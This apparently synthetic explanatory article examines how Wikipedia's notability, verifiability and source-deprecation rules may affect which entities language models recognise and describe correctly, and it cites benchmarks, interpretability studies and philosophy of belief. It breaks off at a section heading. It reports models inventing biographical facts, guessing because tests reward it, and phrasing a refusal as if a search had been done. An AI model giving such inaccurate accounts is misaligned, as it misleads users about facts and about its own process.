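# How notability and inclusion rules in reference works shape what language models treat as real

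## Reference works, language models and the claim that links them

Reference works, such as encyclopedias, knowledge graphs and citation databases, are collections whose editors follow rules about what to admit, keep and remove. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly from these works and from text that developers select using them. Inclusion rules may therefore matter to people who never open a reference work. The rules may affect which people, places, companies and papers a model recognises, whether it describes them correctly, and which it ranks as important.

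### A professor without an article

Reference works differ in how they cover Martin Monperrus, a professor of software technology in Stockholm. KTH's *Martin Monperrus*, his university staff page, lists the courses he examines. *Short biography of Martin Monperrus*, which he wrote himself, adds a 2008 doctorate from Rennes and a fellowship of the engineering society IEEE from January 2026. A search of English Wikipedia found no article about him, but Wikidata, its sister project for structured data, has an item for him. MaRDI portal's *Martin Monperrus*, a record in a German database of mathematical research, includes the number of that Wikidata item and credits him with a single paper, from 2007.

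Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, sent the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers, and checked every answer against his own life. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B answered that no widely recognised figure has that name. Monperrus agrees that he is not a public figure, but he had asked for a biography, so he counts the answer as a failure, though of a different kind from a false statement. xAI's Grok 4 did write a biography, but it contained at least nine errors, including awards he never won, the wrong doctoral supervisor and an interest in photography that he does not have.

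These results are limited evidence. Thirteen models made no factual errors, though some may have avoided them by writing little. GPT-5 nano, one of the thirteen, gave the shortest answer in the test. The test also doesn't link any of the failures to the missing article. And editors may never have decided to keep Monperrus out of Wikipedia, since perhaps nobody has tried to write the article.

Older chatbots failed in the same two ways when asked about another computer scientist. In *For all their apparent competence*, Russell reports that ChatGPT-4 wrote a biography of him that was about half right, while Google's Bard replied that it did not have enough information about him. A Google search for his name and profession put him in the first 26 positions, so plenty of material on the web evidently did not guarantee an answer.

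### What goes into a model and what comes out

An entity is a particular thing with a name. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which tests how models handle invented names, distinguishes entities from general terms such as *nuclear chemistry*. The conference *Computational Methods in Systems Biology* is an entity because its name refers to one existing thing.

An encyclopedia records an entity as an article, while a knowledge graph records it as an entry connected to other entries by labelled relations. The MaRDI portal's graph, for example, records that Monperrus is an "instance of" "human". Wikidata is among the largest open knowledge graphs. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025) reports that Wikidata has more than 100 million concepts and over 560,000 contributing editors, who build it as they go, without a formally fixed scheme, so its coverage is uneven.

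Such records reach a language model as text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, typically a word or a piece of a word at a time. If the collection often places Monperrus at KTH, the model should come to give "KTH" a high probability after the words "Monperrus is a professor at". Pretraining produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, which are not a copy of the collection. *Language Models* (2023), a beginner's guide, explains that models depend heavily on their training data but do not access it exactly. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can produce from its weights alone. When a model with no internet connection names Paris as the capital of France, it uses parametric knowledge.

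The alternative is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a question arrives and the model uses them to answer. A model with web search could open the KTH page and copy Monperrus's title from it. Jung and Gonen note that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude now search the web before answering. Monperrus avoided those versions and queried the models through their programming interfaces. Users do not always know which kind of answer they are getting. *Language Models* recounts how two American lawyers used ChatGPT in 2023 to prepare a court filing that cited nonexistent cases, and later explained that they "did not understand it was not a search engine".

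Those cases were hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. Some contradict known facts, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. Others are fabrications that nobody can verify, such as a claim that someone named Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022. Grok 4 made both kinds of error about Monperrus. It contradicted a fact by naming the wrong supervisor, and it fabricated best-paper awards.

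A true statement about an obscure entity can be as hard to verify as an invented one. Monperrus avoided this problem by making himself the subject of his test. Most researchers have to check a model's answers against Wikipedia or a web search, so the inclusion rules they are studying can also affect their measurements. A model may look less reliable on excluded entities partly because there is less information to check its answers against.

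The remaining possibility is abstention, where the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Instead of abstaining, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They argue that models guess partly because most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so developers who optimise for those tests reward guessing.

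Jung and Gonen's category of abstentions includes requests for more context, suggestions that the user has made a typing error, and replies that decline to give, say, a date while assuming that the thing exists. Qwen3-235B's reply about Monperrus only partly fits this category. It gave no biography, as an abstaining model would, but it presented the gap as a fact about him rather than a limit of the model.

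### The argument in four steps

The claim that inclusion rules shape what models treat as real breaks down into four steps, and each could turn out to be false.

1. Inclusion in a reference work follows rules, applied by people, that do not simply track what exists.
2. Those rules change how much text about an entity reaches a model.
3. The amount of text changes whether the model recognises the entity and describes it correctly.
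4. Inclusion itself makes a difference, beyond the fame that earned it.

Step 1 looks safe, because no encyclopedia is meant to include everything. Wikipedia requires that readers can check an article's contents in published reliable sources (verifiability), and it gives a topic its own article only if the topic passes a test of notability, which depends mainly on coverage in independent sources. People have to judge whether a topic passes. Huq and Ciampaglia describe the case of Clarice Phelps, a nuclear scientist and the first African American woman to help discover a chemical element. Editors disputed whether she was notable enough, and they deleted her biography, reinstated it and deleted it again, although her work on the element had not changed.

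The step would still fail if the omissions depended on what volunteers had time to write and hardly any could be traced to a rule. In that case, volunteers' attention would be the thing to study, and the rules would matter little. Monperrus's missing article could easily be an example. The step would also fail if editors left out only things that do not exist or that nobody has documented, but that is already hard to maintain because Monperrus is in Wikidata and not in Wikipedia.

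Researchers can largely test whether the rules change the supply of training text by counting, at least where the training collection is public. Jung and Gonen search Dolma, an open collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), for exact matches of a name. Researchers could run the same search for entities that narrowly survived or narrowly lost a deletion discussion, the public debate in which Wikipedia editors decide whether an article stays. If the deleted entities appeared about as often as the survivors, that would be strong evidence against step 2. This is a real possibility, because an article is only one document, and Monperrus has a staff page, a personal website and published papers but no article. The step is more plausible if other websites copy the article, or if developers give Wikipedia extra weight when they assemble the training text.

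Step 3 would be wrong if models did about as well on names that appear rarely in their training data as on names that appear thousands of times. The natural test is to ask models about many entities and check the answers, as Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) did in *WildHallucinations* with nearly 8,000 entities from real conversations between people and chatbots. About half of these entities had no Wikipedia page. They asked each model about each entity, split the answers into single claims and used a program to check them against web pages.

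Choices made in this kind of marking can change the result. One of Zhao and colleagues' two scores excludes abstentions, so a model that answers only about famous things can score very well. Their stricter score gives no credit for an abstention or for an answer with even one error. They also dropped every entity with no usable web page left, which removes the most obscure cases, where the amount of text should matter most.

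What a model leaves out is also hard to interpret. *LLMpedia* (2026) comes from a project that has models write whole encyclopedias from parametric knowledge. A later paper from the project, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), warns that one article per subject is only a sample of what the model can produce. The absence of a fact from an article therefore does not show that the model lacks it. We also can't conclude that a subject exists because a model has written an article about it.

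The claim is most vulnerable at step 4. Entities with Wikipedia articles also tend to be discussed in newspapers, books and other websites. When Zhao and colleagues compare models' answers about entities with and without Wikipedia pages, any difference between the two groups mixes the effect of the article with the effect of that other coverage. Separating the two effects requires either comparing entities that have equal coverage elsewhere but only some of which have an article, or training two copies of a model on collections that differ only in the article. If the answers came out the same, fame would explain any difference between the original groups, and inclusion would only be a sign of fame.

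Step 4, that inclusion improves recognition, needs its own evidence, even though it seems to follow from step 2 (inclusion adds text) and step 3 (added text improves recognition). Those two steps could hold for different entities. An article might add a lot of text about an obscure chemist and still leave too little for a model to learn from, while more text about a film star would not improve recognition because the training data already contains plenty.

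### A strong and a weak reading

The claim that inclusion rules shape what language models treat as real can mean two things. The strong reading is that the rules determine what a model's answers treat as true, and the weak reading is that they make the answers more or less likely to treat something as true.

The difference is easier to see with two entities that have the same amount of coverage, *c*, everywhere outside the reference work, only one of which is in it. The strong reading predicts that the model recognises the included entity and fails on the other, more or less whatever *c* is. The weak reading predicts only that, for at least some values of *c*,

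P(recognised | included, *c*) > P(recognised | excluded, *c*),

and that inclusion is the cause of the gap.

Any model that describes an excluded entity correctly, or an included one incorrectly, is evidence against the strong reading. The models in *LLMpedia* write about many subjects that Wikipedia lacks, and where other web sources confirm those articles, the models must have learned from something besides Wikipedia. When Russell asked Bard for a biography of Kara Swisher, it got several details wrong even though she is a very well-known technology reporter. At best, the strong reading could hold only for entities about which a reference work is practically the only source.

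The weak reading has the opposite problem. It is hard to refute because some tiny shift in the odds almost certainly exists, but a shift that small would be of little interest. The important questions are how large the effect is and which entities it falls on. It should be largest where the article makes up a big share of everything written about the entity. Adding or removing one article about Nigeria makes little difference because so many other pages cover the country. But if a short Wikipedia article is the only description of a village in English, deleting it could remove most of what a model might have learned about the village.

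## What it means for a model to treat something as real

A complaint that a chatbot "doesn't think Martin Monperrus is real" could mean that the model doesn't recognize his name, that it denies he exists, or that it gets his career wrong. These failures can occur separately, and an inclusion rule need not affect them all. For example, a Wikipedia article might help a model recognize Monperrus's name without making it more likely to list him among the leading researchers in his field.

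### Five senses and a test for each

In the table, N stands for a person's name. With small changes the same questions work for a company, a disease or a village.

| Sense | What the model does | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Responds to N as a name it has learned | "Do you know the name N?" |
| Existence | States that N exists or once existed | "Is there, or was there ever, a person called N?" |
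| Factual knowledge | Gives correct facts about N | "Where does N work?" |
| Fictional or actual status | Answers as if N belonged to a story, or to the real world | "How could I contact N?" |
| Importance | Ranks N above comparable people | "Who are the ten leading people in N's field?" |

Existence and status are easy to confuse. With an existence question, the user asks directly whether a person exists, while a status question presupposes that the person does, so it is up to the model to correct the user. A model could say that Sherlock Holmes never existed and still, in another conversation, suggest writing to him in Baker Street.

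None of the questions perfectly isolates the sense it is meant to test. A model can answer "yes" to the recognition question about any name, and it might correctly guess that someone with a Polish name was born in Poland. This is one reason researchers also look for recognition inside the model.

### Four hard cases

Sherlock Holmes separates existence from almost everything else. A model trained on English text should recognise him, recite his address and rank him above other detectives, and still answer that he never existed. It is less clear what counts as a correct fact about him. *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities* sets out an analysis that goes back to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, which translates "Sherlock Holmes is smart" as

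∃x (x is Holmes and x is smart).

"Sherlock Holmes is smart" can be read to mean that some existing thing is Holmes and is smart. Nothing is Holmes, so on this reading the sentence is false. "Sherlock Holmes is not smart" is also false if it means that some existing thing is Holmes and is not smart. Most people would still call the first sentence true because they take it as a claim about the stories. Anyone marking a model's answers has to decide beforehand whether truth in the stories counts.

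In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) give some statements a third label, neither true nor false. Some of these come from familiar fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom, a city in a children's cartoon, in the Pacific Ocean. Others describe places with computer-generated names, such as Norminsk. They put 100 of these statements in front of a true statement that a model had previously called true, and counted how often the model stopped calling it true. For statements about cities, the median rate across 21 models was just over 50% after statements about the invented places and 27% after those about the fictional ones.

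Models therefore respond differently to familiar fiction and unfamiliar invention, although neither describes the real world. But this doesn't show that they separate fiction from fact. A rate of 27% is still high, and a page of strange place names may just make a model more likely to answer "false" or "neither" to whatever comes next.

An obscure living scientist, unlike Holmes, exists, but the model has learned little or nothing about the person, so "yes" would be a guess. The model's best answer is that it doesn't know, as it would be for a plausible invented name. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstain on invented names and terms, on rare real ones (at most 15 matches in the Dolma collection) and on common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention on the invented items correlated at 0.755 with abstention on the rare ones, but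 only at 0.322 with abstention on the common ones. This suggests that a model responds to a rare thing much as it does to a thing that doesn't exist, although a correlation doesn't show that the abstention rates were equal.

Invented names are useful for testing models because any fact a model gives about them must be wrong or a coincidence. Jung and Gonen made more than 60,000 invented terms and names. They made many of the names by cutting up the names of real events in Wikidata and recombining the pieces, producing names such as the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" and the historical event "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded everything that appeared in the Dolma corpus. On the full set, six widely used models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing exists, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means.

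The gap was much larger for some models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, set to a low level of reasoning, failed to abstain on 4.7% of questions about whether a sample of invented entities existed, but on 80.4% of questions about where they were or took place. So for most of those names, it gave a location for something it had not said existed. Some of these answers may be more reasonable than they look. A person who had never heard of the invented "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" might also say it took place in Melbourne. Not every model showed a gap. On this sample, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain on 29% of questions about existence and the same share of questions about meaning.

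Nobody can be completely sure that an invented name is new to a model. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes checking the names of made-up cities and countries against GeoNames, a database of places, and then searching the web for them. The paper does not guarantee that the names are absent from pretraining data, which the researchers could not fully inspect. Inclusion rules can also affect this check, because a real village that no database lists would pass it as easily as an invented one.

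When two people share a name, a model can recognize the name without knowing whether a particular one of them exists or what is true of that person. "Michael Jordan" is familiar because of a basketball player, and a model asked about the computer scientist Michael Jordan may draw on that familiarity. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested models on ambiguous names and found that they chose the right reading 85% of the time on average, and as little as 75% of the time when the prompt gave few clues. The models sometimes had the relevant knowledge but applied it inconsistently.

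Models can confuse similar people even when their names differ. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two scientists, added a fact that ruled one of them out, and asked models to choose between them. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of these errors, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. A model that gets a scientist wrong may therefore still have the correct information, and more coverage would not necessarily fix the error.

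### Recognition inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer, or stage of the computation, represents each token as a long list of numbers, *x*. The individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite *x* as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and then to rebuild *x* from it:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*.

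Each *d* is a fixed direction in the space of possible representations, each *a* measures how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises non-zero values of *a*, so the autoencoder has to describe each token with only a few directions. The directions often correspond to something a person can name, such as positive sentiment.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool to look for recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked a model to supply facts about each. If it got at least two facts right they labelled the entity known, if it got them all wrong they labelled it unknown, and they dropped the rest. For every direction they then computed

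(share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active).

They wanted a direction that worked for all four kinds of entity, so they ranked directions by their worst score among the four. One direction was active almost only on known names. Another, which they found by reversing the subtraction, was active on unknown names, including "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". The best directions were in the middle layers.

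A direction that accompanies unfamiliar names might still have no effect on what the model writes. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's representation while it runs:

*x*(new) = *x* + *αd*.

Researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model, which has about two billion parameters, 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity direction made it refuse almost every time, while strengthening the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced refusals a lot. When asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, the unaltered model refused to answer, but it invented an answer when the known-entity direction was strengthened. Strengthening the unknown-entity direction made it refuse a question about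 a famous player.

The experiments also give some idea of the mechanism. Certain attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, carry facts about a name to where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unknown-entity direction weakened their attention even to a known name.

This is good evidence that recognition influences answers, but how much is uncertain. The pushes were about twice as large as the representations they altered, and effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The labels also mix two of the five senses, because Ferrando and colleagues called an entity known only if the model could state facts about it. When asked whether it was sure that it knew a name, the smaller model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, so a model's stated recognition can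 differ from the recognition that researchers find inside it.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its units are features, which are patterns of activity comparable to the directions above. For a question about which sport someone plays, the steps are roughly these:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal is the default.
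2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the name is Michael Jordan's, features for known entities and known answers become active and suppress the refusal.
4. The model answers "basketball".

When Claude is asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name is unfamiliar, so nothing suppresses the refusal, and Claude apologises that it can't find a definitive record of him. Without the chat format, it completes a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball". When Anthropic's researchers switched on the known-answer features during the question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

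A model can hallucinate when known-entity and known-answer features suppress its refusal to a question it can't answer. When the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of these features, though more weakly than Jordan's. The features suppressed the refusal, and Claude, which had no correct title to give, produced a plausible one. When the researchers inhibited the features, Claude eventually refused. The name of the less famous Josh Batson did not activate them, and Claude declined to name a paper by him.

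The Karpathy case suggests how inclusion could do harm. An article that makes a name familiar but supplies few facts might switch off refusal without giving the model enough knowledge to answer correctly, so a little coverage would produce more invention than none. This is a conjecture, since nobody varied the amount of coverage in these experiments. The account of the circuit is also incomplete. Switching on the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong.

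Later work extends the findings to other languages and models. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that layers 4 to 10 contain entity features shared across languages, and that steering still had an effect in Arabic, even though the model wrongly placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The features therefore seem to track whether the model has an answer available, even if that answer is wrong.

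Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), the test set had 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka measured how concentrated each model's internal activity was before it began to answer. The measure separated famous names from invented ones with scores between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 means it always ranked the famous name higher and 0.5 is chance. The scores were just as high when Brzezinka compared famous names with obscure real ones, so the measure detects familiarity and is not a reliable test of existence.

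Familiarity did little to make the answers reliable. Under strict marking, the largest model got every answer right for only 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest for none, although some answers failed because the test cut them short. Unfamiliarity didn't make the models cautious either. In 2,520 answers about athletes, 840 of them about people who don't exist, the four models refused twice and hedged once. Claude 3.5 Haiku's developers had trained it to refuse, and that training apparently connected recognition to refusal. The Bielik models have a similar recognition signal, but it has almost no connection to refusal. These are all small or older models, however, and the largest models of 2026 may work differently.

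### The dispute over belief

The five senses describe what a model does. Whether a model also believes that Monperrus exists depends partly on what a belief is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist views, on which a belief is something stored in a mind, with dispositionalist views, which define belief by the behaviour that goes with it. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the "pure" interpretationist view is that a system has beliefs if an observer can interpret it as having them, a standard that even thermometers might meet. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account sets a standard that is harder to meet because it includes dispositions to conscious experience.

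*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling something inside a model belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results for rewordings, negations and combinations of a claim.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
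- Use: the model relies on it when producing answers.

They insist on several criteria because a single one is easy to satisfy by accident. In earlier work they examined a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal state and predicts whether a sentence is true. It was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences with "not". The probe had evidently picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

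The known-entity directions do fairly well on use, since steering them changes answers, and on uniformity, since they work for players, films, cities and songs. But they are candidates for representing familiarity, which is different from believing that something exists. The evidence that models hold coherent beliefs about existence is discouraging. A model that believed "Battle for Wagner" was fictitious should not give a date for it, yet models often treat the same invented name as fictitious in some answers and real in others.

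Some sceptics deny that language models can have beliefs at all. One argument, which Herrmann and Levinstein attribute to Murray Shanahan, is that a language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses the goal of training with how the model achieves it, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction and humans came to track the truth in the process. The reply counters the claim that models cannot, even in principle, have beliefs. It doesn't show that they have any, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may fail their criteria for belief.

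*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* raises a different objection, that models cannot have the kinds of intentions that would give their words meaning. If so, a model that outputs "there is no such person" has not denied that the person exists. The paper accepts that users can still gain true beliefs from such outputs. Presumably they can gain false ones too.

Even people willing to attribute beliefs to language models disagree about where to look for them. Herrmann and Levinstein favour looking inside models, partly because the usual ways of eliciting human beliefs, such as paying for accurate forecasts, don't make sense for a system that can't receive money. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider the internal methods too fragile and want to ground them in behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have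 a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions for having representations.

Studying inclusion rules doesn't require settling most of this. David Chalmers, whom Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, says a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something, whether or not it really believes it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar line. It tests whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its outputs, and grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything. Under any of these theories, if adding an article changes what a model outputs about Monperrus, the change matters to people who ask about him.

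Quasi-belief requires some consistency. If a model's output denies that a thing exists but later gives a date for it, neither answer alone shows what the model quasi-believes. A study that uses only one kind of question may therefore measure the effect of its wording as much as the effect of inclusion in reference works.

### Whether silence counts as denial

A model can give no information about someone without denying that the person exists. The answer "I don't know who that is" leaves open whether the person exists, while "there is no such person" is false if they do. A name's absence from a list of ten leading chemists has even less to do with whether the person exists, because the list has only ten places.

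Some abstentions presuppose that the thing exists, as when a model declines only to give a date. Jung and Gonen found that such replies made up a relatively large share of the abstentions on common concepts. In a sample of 64 abstentions, about 17% introduced false or invented claims about related things.

Silence can still be evidence, even when it is not a denial. Bayes' rule gives its strength:

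odds that N is invented, after silence = odds before × P(silence | N invented) / P(silence | N real).

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a model is silent about 90% of invented people, 5% of famous real people and 80% of obscure real people. Its silence about N then multiplies the odds that N is invented by 18 if a real N would be famous, but by only 1.125 if a real N would be obscure. Silence is therefore weakest as evidence about the people reference works are most likely to leave out.

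How often a model refuses to answer also depends on whether its developers rewarded guessing, a problem Kalai and colleagues describe. The Bielik models almost never refused, so counting refusals would have shown hardly any difference between a famous athlete and an invented one.

The wording of a refusal can also mislead users. In its reply about Michael Batkin, Claude mentioned the lack of a "definitive record", which suggests that it had searched for one, though it had not. A user may conclude that Batkin does not exist, or at least that nobody has written about him.

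## How Wikipedia decides what gets an article

Whether English Wikipedia has an article about a person, company or village depends mainly on what other people have already published about it. Volunteer editors wrote the inclusion rules and can change them by agreement.

### The general test

Under the general test in Wikipedia's notability guideline, as worded in April 2024, editors presume that any topic merits its own article if it "has received significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject". Each of these terms has a fairly specific meaning.

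- Significant coverage deals with the topic directly and in detail, although the topic doesn't have to be the source's main subject. A book-length history of IBM counts for IBM. A newspaper's remark that Bill Clinton played in a school band called Three Blind Mice doesn't count for the band.
- Reliable sources have editorial integrity, which usually means that someone besides the writer checks the work. They can be in any language and need not be online.
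- Independent sources come from people with no connection to the subject. This rules out press releases, advertisements, autobiographies and the subject's own website.
- Sources should also be secondary, meaning that their authors discuss the subject at one remove, as a historian does. A diary is a primary source. Editors generally expect more than one secondary source, and they usually count several articles from one publisher as a single source.
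- "Presumed" means that coverage creates an assumption in the topic's favour, which a deletion discussion can still overturn.

Editors disagree about how much detail makes coverage significant, as Wikipedia's essay *What is significant coverage?* acknowledges. They also have to find the sources. An article without citations can meet the notability guideline if good books about its subject exist, but once an editor has challenged the article, merely saying that such books exist rarely persuades anyone. A subject covered only in an undigitised local archive is therefore at a disadvantage, even though the guideline accepts offline sources.

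### Professors, companies, athletes and villages

Some subjects have their own guidelines. Under Wikipedia's *Notability (academics)*, a scholar who meets any one of eight criteria is notable, even if they fail the general test. Scholars most commonly qualify because other researchers cite their work heavily. They can also qualify with a highly prestigious award, a named chair at a major university or the chief editorship of a major journal.

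A fellowship of a highly selective society also qualifies a person for an article, and the guideline gives the IEEE as its example. Monperrus is an IEEE fellow, and the society's own publications would be enough to document this. Unless editors have changed this criterion since 2024, he is eligible for an article, so he is a poor example of someone the rules exclude.

Scholars in poorer countries may find it harder to show that they qualify. According to the guideline, the two main citation indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, are incomplete for less developed countries and omit citations in books.

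The significant coverage requirement is stricter for companies. An athlete's biography needs at least one source with significant coverage, and statistics databases don't count. The requirements are loosest for settlements, because editors typically presume that a legally recognised, populated place is notable however small it is. An official record of the place may then be enough, so a mistaken record can lead to an article about a village that never existed.

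Under Wikipedia's guideline *Notability (people)*, an entry in a country's standard national biographical dictionary counts in a person's favour, so that dictionary's editors help determine who gets a Wikipedia article.

### What the rules leave open

Notability decides only whether a topic gets its own article. Other policies govern the article's content, above all verifiability, which applies to every statement. Editors also give each fact or opinion space in proportion to its coverage in reliable sources, a principle they call due weight. Wikipedia's essay *Notability vs. prominence* describes notability as a threshold and due weight as a continuum.

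A topic that isn't notable enough for its own article can still appear in Wikipedia. If a related article exists, editors often merge the material into it; otherwise, they generally delete the page. For example, a chemist without a biography might still have a paragraph in an article about her laboratory. So researchers can't assume that Wikipedia has no text about a topic just because the topic lacks its own article.

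None of these rules tests whether a subject exists. Under the notability guideline, existence alone doesn't make a subject notable, and millions of real shops, streets and people don't qualify, although a fictional character like Sherlock Holmes easily does. Verifiability doesn't establish that a subject exists either, because a reliable source can be wrong.

The guideline describes Wikipedia as a lagging indicator, since a topic becomes notable only after the outside world has noticed it. Inclusion is therefore tied to fame by design, which makes step 4 even harder to test.

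### A company with four sources

Suppose someone drafts an article about Tarnbeck Boats, an invented company that builds fishing boats in a small port. The draft cites four sources.

| Source | Significant? | Reliable? | Independent? | Secondary? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long feature on the boatyard's history by a staff reporter at the regional newspaper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
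| One sentence in a national newspaper's article about a rival yard | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Profile on a business magazine's contributor blog, based on the company's brochure | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Eight pages in a historian's book on the region's shipbuilding, from a university press | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A source has to meet every condition, so the national newspaper's fame doesn't help. Wikipedia's *notability quiz* rejects similar sources for an imaginary company called Acme, including a one-sentence mention in the *New York Times* and a profile on a Forbes blog.

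Tarnbeck Boats has two sources left, from different authors and publishers, which is probably just enough. A second feature in the regional newspaper would add little, because editors would usually count both features as one source. If they decided the newspaper was unreliable, the book would be the only source left.

### The list of perennial sources

Editors record many such decisions in Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, which they started in 2018. It covers outlets whose reliability editors repeatedly discuss. A source normally gets onto the list after two significant discussions or one request for comment, a formal public debate that ends with a statement of what editors agreed. A discussion can count as significant when only two editors comment on the source's reliability, if it takes place on the reliable sources noticeboard, the forum for such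 questions, and has the source's name in its heading.

An outlet that isn't on the list has no rating, good or bad. For the rest, the main grades are:

- generally reliable, such as the Associated Press
- no consensus, or usable depending on the context, such as *National Review* and *Salon*
- generally unreliable, such as the Daily Kos and *The Federalist*, which editors should normally avoid and never use for information about living people
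- deprecated, such as the *Daily Mail* and RT, which editors may cite only in exceptional cases.

According to Wikipedia's information page on deprecated sources, a deprecated source no longer counts towards notability. A bot usually reverts links to it added by unregistered and very new users, while other editors see a warning that they can dismiss. Blacklisting is a separate measure, used mainly against spam, and the software will not save an edit that links to a blacklisted site.

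The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, became Wikipedia's first deprecated source in February 2017. Editors who supported the decision cited the paper's reputation for "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Opponents answered that the paper was reliable on some subjects and may have been more reliable in the past. *The Times* wrote in an editorial that it suspected the editors simply disliked the *Mail*'s opinions. Editors challenged the decision, but a second request for comment upheld it in 2019.

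Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that once Wikipedia editors had deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median time a citation to it stayed in an article fell by more than two-thirds.

### From a newspaper to the people it wrote about

When editors deprecate a newspaper, every entity it covered in depth loses one source that counts towards notability. A film star might go from 200 sources to 199, which makes no difference. Tarnbeck Boats would go from two to one, and an editor could reasonably propose deleting its article. An entity that only this newspaper covered would go from one to zero and fail the general test however generously editors read it, even though the entity itself hasn't changed.

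When Wikipedia deprecates a source, articles that rely on it stay up unless somebody notices the problem and nominates them for deletion. An article can also survive if its subject meets a subject-specific guideline, as a village might.

Wikipedia editors judge individual facts by their sources, as they do entities. If material in a deprecated source doesn't appear in a better one, editors may assume it is incorrect. In *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 365* (2021), from Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, one editor defended this by arguing that independent, reliable sources will probably have published anything suitable for the encyclopedia. Another objected that deprecation doesn't entitle editors to remove a source on sight. Editors can also accept a fact from a deprecated source if a reliable outlet repeats it. In *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 404* (2023), an editor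 explained that if the BBC reports something, its endorsement counts even if the *Daily Mail* published the same information.

The assumption that a more reliable source will have covered the same subject is reasonable for a celebrity scandal but much weaker for a council election in a town with one newspaper. It may also fail in countries where the state controls most of the press, because Wikipedia's deprecated sources include the state broadcasters CGTN of China and Press TV of Iran. Editors may be right that these outlets publish propaganda, but deprecating them could still exclude the only detailed English coverage of a factory or a provincial official.

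### The political dispute over the list

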